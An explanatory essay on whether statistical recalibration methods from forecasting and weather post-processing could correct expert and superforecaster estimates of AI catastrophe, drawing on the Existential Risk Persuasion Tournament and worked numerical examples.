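# Can past forecasting records be used to correct expert estimates of AI catastrophe?

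## The estimates in question and what it means to be calibrated

Estimates of AI catastrophe are probabilities that researchers and forecasters give for artificial intelligence killing a large share of humanity, or all of it. People in the AI industry call such a number "p(doom)". Nobody can check these estimates in time to act on them, because a forecast for 2100 resolves in 2100, and nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Weather forecasters, by contrast, see their errors within days and use them to correct later forecasts. Recalibration means replacing each stated probability with a corrected one, using a rule learned from past forecasts and their outcomes. Forecasting researchers don't yet know whether a rule learned from questions with known answers can correct estimates of AI catastrophe.

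The estimates that might need correcting vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that a figure like this sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Also that September, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, without giving a figure (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). No rule can recalibrate a phrase like this, so the proposal applies only to people who give both a number and a date.

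They also have to commit to a definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reported that a panel of 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. These figures are high compared with most estimates of extinction, but the panel's definition of catastrophe was much broader. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack could therefore count as a catastrophe because of its financial losses, even if nobody died.

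### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful set of such estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the team spent about six months on definitions alone, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction means that AI wipes out humanity or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people.

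The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters had earned the title by their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or long-run risk in general. The tournament's full report lists 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar, in an overview written with the institute, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the same counts. Both overviews have evidently swapped the figures, since Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.

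These experts do not represent their fields, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 500 people applied, research assistants screened them for expertise, and those who stayed were willing to spend months on the exercise. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI extinction is common. A correction learned from this group's errors might not work for a different panel of AI researchers, whose errors might differ.

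Participants went through four stages:

- each person forecast alone, before seeing anybody else's numbers;
- superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and all could revise;
- the organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other;
- each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and could revise once more.

At every stage, participants wrote down the reasons for their estimates, and the organisers paid prizes for good explanations. Everyone answered the questions on catastrophe and extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

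Paying people for accuracy was harder. For the shorter-run questions, the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. But a bonus in 2100 would motivate no one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They proposed reciprocal scoring instead, in which forecasters earn money by predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger describes a test of the method in which 1,500 members of the public answered questions that soon resolved. The 500 people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as the 500 paid for accuracy, and both groups beat the 500 who had no incentive.

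On the XPT's long-run questions, participants earned money only for predicting others' answers, not for giving their own probabilities, which are the headline figures. This matters for recalibration because participants were rewarded for accuracy on the shorter-run forecasts, from which one would learn a correction, but not on the estimates to be corrected.

The table gives the median final forecasts, with the number of people behind each.

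| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but the medians don't show most of the disagreement. According to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, estimates for that question across both groups, excluding seven respondents, range from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

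Months of argument did little to close the gap, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when any embarrassing feedback was further away. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

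Reciprocal scores offered one possible way to choose between the camps. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

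All of these numbers date from October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the same 10% threshold in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. The XPT remains the natural test case because its participants also answered questions that have already resolved. The economist Matt Clancy, who used the tournament's results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treats them as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe but warns that this does not make them correct.

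### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome alone will not show whether the 3% or the 0.38% estimate was closer to the truth.

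Consider three invented forecasters who answer the same 100 questions. Thirty of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| A | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| B | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| C | 40% | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 60% | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Forecaster A is calibrated because the frequency matches the stated probability in both rows. Forecaster B is also calibrated but knows only how often events of this sort happen, so B's forecasts don't help anyone know which events to prepare for.

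B lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Forecaster C discriminates perfectly, having given 60% to every event that happened and 40% to every event that did not. Yet C is badly calibrated, because about 40% of the events given a 40% probability should have happened, and none did.

Recalibration can improve C's forecasts but not B's. Someone who had seen C's record could replace each 60% with a number near 100% and each 40% with a number near zero, and would then have excellent forecasts. But any rule that turns one number into another would change all of B's 30% forecasts to the same new value, and 30% was already right on average. Similarly, recalibrating the estimates of any group of experts can change how high or how confident they are, but it cannot add information that the estimates did not contain.

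### Two scores and a scale

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with one of two scores, and for both a lower value is better in the form used here. Write p for the stated probability, and let o equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between them:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

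The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred:

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The same 70% forecast scores −ln(0.7) = 0.36.

Under either rule, forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The choice of p affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q.

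Both scores reward calibration and discrimination together. Averaged over the 100 questions, the Brier scores are 0.15 for forecaster A, 0.16 for C and 0.21 for B. B scores worst despite being well calibrated, and C scores almost as well as A although C's probabilities are wrong in every row.

The Brier and log scores treat small probabilities differently. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it 3% and another gave it 0.38%. Their Brier scores are close, at 0.94 and 0.99, because the Brier score can't exceed 1. Their log scores are 3.5 and 5.6. The log score has no upper limit, and a forecast of exactly zero for an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. In the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader noticed that the lowest superforecaster answer for AI extinction by 2030 was zero, though rounding may explain this.

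For the same reason, researchers who recalibrate forecasts seldom work with percentages directly. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Three conversions show how the scale behaves:

- 50% becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0;
- 3% becomes ln(0.03/0.97) = −3.48;
- 0.38% becomes ln(0.0038/0.9962) = −5.57.

The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100 differ by less than three percentage points, but they are 2.09 apart in log-odds, the same distance as between 50% and 89%. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, so a forecast corrected on this scale always converts back to a valid probability.

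The log-odds scale also helps us judge how much the raw answers depend on wording. According to a comment under the announcement of the XPT results, when the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their answers were six orders of magnitude lower. For small probabilities, that is a shift of nearly 14 in log-odds, more than six times the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. We can't tell from these reasons how much smaller the effect was.

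### The proposal

The proposal is to compare the probabilities a group of forecasters gave on questions that have since resolved with what happened, and find the rule that would have brought those probabilities closest to the outcomes. The same rule would then be applied to the group's estimates of AI catastrophe, which nobody can check. For example, if the experts' odds on the resolved questions were consistently twice as high as they should have been, halving their odds would turn their 3% for extinction into 1.5%, and their 12% for catastrophe into 6.4%.

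This works only if enough questions have resolved to distinguish a real tendency in the forecasts from luck on a few outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the XPT's 172 questions as resolved, presumably treating each date as a separate question.

The resolved questions must also include small probabilities, because the estimates that need correcting are small. Karger notes that most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 below 0.5%.

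Finally, the errors must transfer: people who were too confident, or too pessimistic, about benchmark results and energy prices over two years would have to be wrong in the same direction and to a similar degree about human extinction over eight decades. Critics object that AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases. Karger says the step from events with a known base rate to events without one is very hard to understand, but proposes approaching it gradually. Forecasters could start with the chance that lightning kills a given person this year, for which good statistics exist, and then estimate the same chance fifty years from now, for which those statistics are a weaker guide.

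## How a correction is fitted to a track record

To find a recalibration rule, researchers pair each past forecast with its outcome, choose a family of possible rules, and pick the rule in that family that best fits the pairs. Before applying the rule, they test it on questions they did not use to fit it.

### Collecting the pairs

The pairs should contain the same kind of forecast as the ones being corrected. The XPT's headline estimates are group medians, so the matching track record consists of the same group's medians on resolved questions. Using every individual answer would give many more pairs, but no more outcomes. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), for example, uses 694,442 forecasts from 9,480 people, but these cover only 303 questions, each with one outcome.

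Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% need special treatment because their log-odds are infinite. In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022) moved every forecast 0.1% of the way towards 50% for one of the methods they tested. They knew of no principled way to choose the size of such an adjustment. It makes no practical difference to a forecast of 70%, but it would raise the superforecasters' 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 to 0.05%, about 500 times as high, before any recalibration. The AI forecasting agent that Murphy (2026) describes in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* has a cruder limit and cannot submit a probability below 2%.

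### A straight line in log-odds

The most common family of maps is a straight line on the log-odds scale. If p is the stated probability, q the corrected one, and logit(p) is short for ln(p/(1 − p)), the map is

logit(q) = a + b logit(p)

The same rule in terms of odds is

q/(1 − q) = e^a × (p/(1 − p))^b

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) lists many studies in which this map, or the simpler version with a = 0, made forecasts more accurate. Machine-learning researchers call the map Platt scaling.

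When a = 0, a slope b above 1 corrects underconfidence by moving every forecast away from 50%, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving every forecast towards 50%. The intercept a corrects a general tendency to expect events too often or too rarely by multiplying all the odds by the same number, e^a. When a = 0 and b = 1, the map leaves every forecast unchanged.

In an invented record, a group gave 20% to 100 questions, of which 10 came true, and 60% to another 100, of which 50 came true. The map should turn 20% into 10% and 60% into 50%. In log-odds, it should take −1.39 to −2.20 and 0.41 to 0. The straight line that does both has slope b = 1.23 and intercept a = −0.50. The slope is above 1 because the group was a little too timid, and the intercept is negative because it expected too many events to happen.

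The line also gives corrections for probabilities the group never forecast. A forecast of 40% would become 27%, and one of 3% would become 0.85%. The second figure deserves less trust because the group never gave a probability below 20%, so the record doesn't show whether the line stays straight that far down.

Real track records contain many different probabilities, and no line passes through all the observed frequencies. Researchers therefore usually choose the a and b that give the corrected forecasts the lowest average log score, which is called logistic regression. This calculation sometimes has no solution. Forecaster C in the previous section discriminated perfectly, so every increase in b improves the score and no value is best. Even when a best value exists, estimates of a and b from a few dozen questions are very uncertain.

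Some researchers minimise the Brier score instead, so forecasts in the middle of the range largely determine the slope. Suppose b = 1.5 and the event does not happen. Moving a forecast from 30% to 22% improves its Brier score by 0.042, while moving one from 3% to 0.54% improves it by less than 0.001. When Alur and colleagues (2025) recalibrated an AI system's forecasts in *AIA Forecaster*, the biggest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

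### Testing on questions left out

The best-fitting line can never score worse than the original forecasts on the questions used to fit it, because one of the candidate lines leaves every forecast unchanged. A fair test therefore needs other questions. Powell and colleagues split their questions into ten parts, fitted the correction on nine and scored it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test once. A stricter version leaves out one question at a time.

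Even this test shows only that the map works on more questions of the same sort. Alur and colleagues also ran a harder test, fitting maps on one collection of questions and scoring them on another. Their main test set was an early version of ForecastBench, a public benchmark with 498 questions on subjects such as politics, economics and technology. The table gives the Brier scores for the AI system's forecasts, which scored 0.1140 before correction.

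| Map | Slope fixed in advance at 1.73 | Fitted on ForecastBench, one question left out at a time | Fitted on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

The straight line lost about half its benefit when it was fitted on the other benchmark, and isotonic regression, a more flexible method, lost almost all of its benefit. A slope taken from theory did nearly as well as one fitted on ForecastBench itself.

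### Maps that can bend

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never receive a lower corrected one. It groups the forecasts by stated probability, from lowest to highest, and calculates how often the events in each group happened. Where a group has a lower frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives them their combined frequency. For example, if events given 10% happened 20% of the time and an equal number given 20% happened 10% of the time, both forecasts become 15%. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) describes the method as sorting forecasts into bins whose boundaries depend on the data.

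The result is a staircase instead of a line, which works well for a large record with an irregular pattern of errors but badly for rare events. If none of the events in the lowest bin happened, the map changes every forecast in that bin to exactly 0%, and the log score is infinite if even one such event later happens. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could easily fall in the same bin and be corrected to the same number.

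Beta calibration is a compromise with three fitted numbers. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

logit(q) = c + b₁ ln(p) − b₂ ln(1 − p)

This is the straight line again when b₁ and b₂ are equal, but when they differ, the map can treat low and high probabilities differently. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to zero, so the corrected probability depends almost entirely on b₁ and c. For p near 1, it depends almost entirely on b₂ and c. The map can therefore correct a group that is overconfident about unlikely events and underconfident about likely ones.

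*Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that beta calibration can still produce only certain shapes of correction curve, and recommends more flexible methods for forecasts with severe and complicated errors. For estimates of AI catastrophe, the larger problem is that beta calibration has an extra number to fit. Only resolved questions with small stated probabilities help much in estimating b₁, and few of those questions resolve yes.

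### Why averages need extremizing

Forecasting researchers often apply the straight-line map, with a slope above 1, to the average of a group's forecasts. They call this extremizing because it pushes the average towards 0% or 100%. In a passage quoted in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and a co-author describe it as a final tweak that might turn 70% into 85% and 30% into 15%. This is a slope of about 2. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, used the method to win a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

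An average can be too cautious even when everyone in the group is calibrated. Suppose two people think a government is equally likely to fall or survive. Each then learns a different piece of evidence and raises their estimate to 70%, so the average is 70%. But somebody who had both pieces and knew they were independent would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4) and arrive at 84%. The log-odds of 84% are twice those of 70%, so the right slope is 2. If the two people had read the same newspaper article instead, 70% would be correct and the right slope would be 1.

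How much to extremize therefore depends on how much information a group's members share. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because each member already uses most of what the team knows. The XPT's participants spent months reading one another's arguments, which suggests that the slope for their forecasts should also be close to 1.

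Han and Budescu report two further explanations from Baron and colleagues (2014):

- Errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the right answer is 97%, a forecaster can be too high by at most three points but too low by many more, and this drags the average towards 50%.
- People who feel that they lack information hold back, because they confuse their own confidence with the confidence that the best-informed forecast would deserve.

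Baron and colleagues also found that experts' forecasts need less extremizing than other people's, and that medians need less than means. Both findings apply to the XPT's headline figures, which are medians of forecasts by experts and superforecasters.

Individual forecasters often need the opposite correction. Many of the studies that Han and Budescu review found people mostly overconfident, which calls for a slope below 1. A group can contain overconfident people and still have an underconfident average, so a slope fitted to individual answers may be wrong for the group's average, and vice versa.

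### What extremizing has gained

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events to test a formula for combining predictions. The formula has one adjustable number, which limits the risk of fitting it to chance patterns, and it beat several widely used methods.

Turner and colleagues (2014) fitted both a and b, using another group of forecasters from the same tournament. According to Han and Budescu, correcting each person's forecast first and then averaging the results in log-odds worked best. On 176 resolved questions, this lowered the Brier score by about 27% compared with a plain average, while averaging first and correcting afterwards lowered it by about 22%. The slope fitted to individual forecasts was only 1.16, but the intercept roughly halved everyone's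 odds. Most of the events had not happened, and the forecasters had overestimated their probability.

Powell and colleagues used 462 questions from the Good Judgment Project, each with about 500 forecasters. Extremizing the average forecast with a fitted slope of 3.4 cut the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061. When they also accounted for whether a minority of forecasters disagreed strongly with the rest, and in which direction, the score fell to 0.046. This last gain came from extra information, so recalibrating the average could not have produced it.

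The same researchers tried their method on 500 general-knowledge statements, half of them true. The slope was again large, at about 4, but this time the intercept was clearly negative. The average forecast was above 50% for about three-quarters of the statements. Powell and colleagues suspect that the false statements sounded credible because they were altered versions of true ones. An intercept can therefore reflect how the questions were written as much as how the forecasters think.

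Results for AI forecasters are more mixed. Alur and colleagues used a fixed slope of 1.73, the square root of 3, to avoid tuning their system to the benchmark. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) is the source of that number, and it proves that extremizing by a fixed factor can outperform plain averaging. The proof covers forecasts of quantities, such as a price, but Alur and colleagues applied the factor to the log-odds of probabilities. This improved the Brier score by about 6%.

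*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same slope to a different system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and that system's Brier score got 1.68% worse. Murphy, who fitted the map instead of setting it in advance, found small gains for the model Kimi K2.5 but no statistically clear overall gain for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A slope that helped one forecaster can evidently harm another, even on questions from the same benchmark.

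Alur and colleagues also found that a slope of 1.72 would have worked best for the superforecasters on ForecastBench. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that superforecaster teams need little extremizing. The difference may arise because the benchmark used the median of about eight survey answers per question, and people answering a survey may share less information than a team does.

### The wrong side of 50%

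Alur and colleagues warn that extremizing with a = 0 makes a forecast worse whenever the average is on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose the average is 40% and the event happens. A slope of 3 lowers the forecast to 23%, and the Brier score rises from 0.36 to 0.59. In the Good Judgment Project data, the average was on the right side for about 91% of questions, which is why extremizing improved scores so much overall. It still made the score worse on roughly 15% of questions.

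For rare events, it is also doubtful that forecasts should be extremized away from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so extremizing should raise the forecast. With a slope of 1.5, extremizing away from 50% lowers it to 22%, while extremizing away from the base rate of 20% raises it to 36%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* likewise questions the usual choice of 50%.

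The straight-line map can do this through its intercept. To leave a base rate r unchanged, the intercept has to be

a = (1 − b) logit(r)

The value of r for rain comes from weather records. No such record exists for human extinction, so anyone who extremizes the XPT estimates has to choose r by judgement.

### Correcting 3% and 0.38%

The AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction by 2100 has log-odds of −3.48. A correction with a = 0 and b = 1.5 multiplies this by 1.5 to get −5.21, which converts back to a probability of 0.54%. The table shows how several maps change the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

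| Map | a | b | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 1 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extremize away from 50% | 0 | 1.5 | 0.54% | 0.024% | 23 |
| Shrink towards 50% | 0 | 0.7 | 8.1% | 2.0% | 4.1 |
| Triple the odds | 1.10 | 1 | 8.5% | 1.1% | 7.5 |
| Extremize away from 1% | 2.30 | 1.5 | 5.1% | 0.23% | 22 |

None of these maps comes from the XPT's own track record. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* had already used a slope of 1.5 to sharpen averages of Good Judgment Project forecasts, but it took that value from an earlier study rather than tuning it to the data.

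Whether recalibration makes AI extinction look more or less likely depends on the fitted values of a and b. A track record of underconfidence would push the experts' estimate below 1% if a = 0, and one of overconfidence could push it above 8%. The slope b doesn't determine the direction by itself. With b = 1.5, the experts' estimate falls if the map leaves 50% unchanged and rises if it leaves 1% unchanged.

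The size of the correction is just as sensitive. With the slope of about 3 that fit the Good Judgment Project's averages, and no intercept, the experts' 3% would become 0.003%, or about one in 34,000. That slope came from averages of hundreds of people's forecasts, on questions where about a fifth of the events happened. Applying it to a median of 29 experts would require evidence that they make similar errors.

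Correcting both groups' estimates with the same map also cannot make them agree unless it discards the difference between them. The gap of 2.09 between their log-odds becomes 2.09 × b, because the intercept shifts both estimates by the same amount and cancels out. A slope below 1 narrows the gap, but only a slope of zero closes it, and then everyone receives the same probability whatever they said. Any other strictly increasing map also leaves the two groups with different probabilities. Isotonic regression can give them the same probability, but only if their estimates fall on the same flat step.

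Using a separate map for each group could move their estimates closer together or further apart. For example, if the experts' odds on resolved questions were typically 2.8 times too high and the superforecasters' 2.8 times too low, correcting for these errors would put both groups at about 1.1%. Each map also needs its own a and b, fitted to that group's forecasts on the same few dozen resolved questions.

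## How weather and climate forecasts are corrected against past errors

Weather services fit corrections of this kind every day, using far more data than a few dozen resolved questions. Their computer models calculate how the atmosphere will develop from its present state, and the calculations go wrong in regular ways. For example, a model whose grid is too coarse to show a mountain range will forecast too much rain for the range's dry side. Meteorologists call the removal of these errors post-processing.

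### Model Output Statistics

The US National Weather Service began issuing corrected probabilities of rain for the eastern United States in February 1969. In January 1972, a national version replaced a product that human forecasters had made by judgement (Dallavalle 2020, *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*). In December of that year, Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry published the paper that defined the method, Model Output Statistics (MOS), as finding a statistical relationship between the thing to be forecast and the variables that a numerical model has forecast (quoted in NOAA's *What is MOS?*).

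The relationship is usually a linear regression:

Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

Y is the local weather, such as tomorrow's highest temperature at one airport. The Xs are predictors, including the model's forecasts, recent observations and the time of year. A computer first picks the predictor that reduces the error most, then the one that helps most when added to the first, and so on until further predictors add little. The developers settled on ten predictors for maximum temperature.

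For a yes-or-no event such as rain, Y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, and the equation gives an approximate probability. Because the equation fits a straight line to the probability instead of to its log-odds, it can produce answers below 0% or above 100%.

The early developers had little data and handled the shortage differently for different kinds of weather. For wind, about 200 past cases per station were enough to fit separate equations for each one. For rain they had too few cases, so they pooled all the stations and fitted a single equation. They did the same for low cloud, partly because it is rare. Pooling provides more cases, but it assumes that the model's errors are much the same everywhere. Combining questions on AI, energy prices and disease to get a usable XPT track record requires a similar assumption.

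The developers of MOS also fitted a separate equation for each forecast horizon. A weather model is less accurate about the day after tomorrow than about tomorrow, so the fitted coefficients give its longer-range forecasts less weight. The XPT's track record covers questions that resolved within about three years, so a correction for 2100 would have to use an equation fitted at a much shorter horizon. MOS avoids this even when the horizons differ by twelve hours.

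In the early tests, MOS forecasts of maximum temperature were less accurate than the official forecasts made by people, and they were too warm or too cold in particular months. Adding the time of year as a predictor removed most of this bias. Glahn and Lowry suspected that some of the rest came from changes to the weather model while they were collecting their sample. They suspected the same cause when their forecasts of frozen precipitation were biased on new data.

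Glahn and Lowry stated in 1968 that the model should change little while the sample accumulates and should still be essentially the same when the correction is used. NOAA still lists this as a limitation of model output statistics (MOS), because a changed model requires new equations and a new sample. It also notes that MOS does not account for unusual climatic conditions.

### Correcting the uncertainty as well as the forecast

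Weather services run many forecasts for the same period, using slightly different starting conditions or different models, to see how far the results diverge. They call the set of results an ensemble. The range of an ensemble is typically too narrow, so the real weather falls outside it too often. A good correction therefore has to adjust the uncertainty as well as the central forecast.

The standard method comes from Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, published in 2005. In its simplest form, it replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has

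mean = a + bX

variance = c + dS²

where X is the ensemble's average and S² is its variance. The numbers a and b correct the central forecast, much as an intercept and slope correct a probability. The numbers c and d set the uncertainty. If the ensemble's members disagree more on days when their average turns out to be further off, d will be large. If their disagreement says nothing about the likely error, d will be close to zero, and every forecast will get the same uncertainty.

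Gneiting and colleagues mostly used a fuller version that gives each ensemble member its own weight. Using only the ensemble average made the scores up to 7% worse.

To choose these numbers, they needed a score for a whole distribution instead of a single probability. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

Here y is the observed value, F(t) is the forecast probability that the value will be t or lower, and 1[t ≥ y] equals 1 if t is at least y and 0 otherwise. For temperature, this amounts to taking the forecast probabilities that it will be at most 5 degrees, at most 5.1 degrees and so on, giving each a Brier score and adding up the scores. The result is in degrees, and lower is better. If the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the size of the error.

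The table gives the CRPS for three invented forecasts that all have a mean of 10°C.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | CRPS if it turns out to be 10°C | CRPS if it turns out to be 13°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.23 | 2.44 |
| 2°C | 0.47 | 1.99 |
| 4°C | 0.93 | 1.79 |

The confident forecast scores best when it is right and worst when it is off by three degrees. Over many days, a forecast gets the lowest, and therefore best, average score when its stated uncertainty matches its actual errors.

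They preferred the CRPS to the log score because a few very bad forecasts can dominate the log score. In their tests, fitting with the log score produced distributions that were too wide. The CRPS suits daily weather, where one freak storm shouldn't determine the correction for every ordinary day, but it is less suited to catastrophes, where the rare, very bad miss matters most.

### What ensemble regression gained

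The test used a five-member ensemble's two-day forecasts of air pressure and temperature in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. If the ensemble were well calibrated, the observed value would be equally likely to fall below all five forecasts, above all five or into any of the four gaps between them. It should therefore lie within the ensemble's range 66.7% of the time.

For each day's forecast, the researchers fitted the correction to the 40 most recent days with data. They compared the corrected forecasts with the raw ensemble and with a simpler method that only removed each member's average bias.

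| Forecast | Pressure: within the range | Pressure: CRPS | Temperature: within the range | Temperature: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 1.61 | 28.7% | 2.07 |
| Bias removed | 40.7% | 1.66 | 31.1% | 1.89 |
| Ensemble regression | 65.9% | 1.39 | 68.6% | 1.61 |

Ensemble regression lowered the CRPS by 16% for pressure and 15% for temperature, compared with removing the bias alone. Its forecast ranges contained the observed value about as often as they should. In later preliminary tests, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts found that ensemble regression gave the best results of several methods for every weather variable it tried.

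Removing the bias alone made the pressure forecasts' calibration worse. It moved the five members closer to the truth but also closer to one another, and the truth fell outside their narrower range more often. Correcting the general level of a set of forecasts can therefore make them more overconfident. The same could happen to expert estimates if someone fitted an intercept and ignored the slope.

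The correction used a lot of data, about 6,300 pressure readings from the region's weather stations in an average 40-day period. These readings were far from independent, because a pressure system covers many stations at once, and Gneiting and colleagues point out that they had only 39 days to test on. The XPT's 38 resolved questions have a similar weakness, since several may concern the same trend at different dates, and there are far fewer of them than there were pressure readings.

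### How much of the past to use

Gneiting and colleagues tried every window from 19 to 62 days. The pressure forecasts improved sharply as the window grew to 30 days, changed little up to 45 days, and then slowly got worse. A few odd days can change the fitted numbers when the window is short, and a long window includes days from another season, when the model made different errors.

Two-day forecasts suit this approach because their errors are known two days later. The correction for 30 June used forecasts whose outcomes became known that same day. A two-year forecast can't be checked for two years, so the newest one usable for correction is always at least that old. For an 80-year horizon, the newest usable forecast would date from the 1940s, before anyone made forecasts about AI.

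Upgrades to the weather model shorten the usable past further, since each upgrade changes the errors. To get around this, Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, in *Reforecasts* (2006), ran the 1998 version of a US weather model, unchanged, for every day since 1979, using only the weather data for each starting date. This gave them 25 years of hindcasts, which meteorologists call reforecasts. Each day had 15 forecasts reaching 15 days ahead. The computers and storage cost about $90,000.

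To correct a rain forecast with this archive, they followed four steps:

- take today's average forecast for a small region;
- find the past forecasts that look most like it, among those for the same horizon and time of year;
- look up how much rain fell on those dates;
- use the share of dates with heavy rain as the probability of heavy rain.

For example, if more than 10 mm of rain fell after 50 of the 75 most similar past forecasts, the corrected probability of that much rain is 67%.

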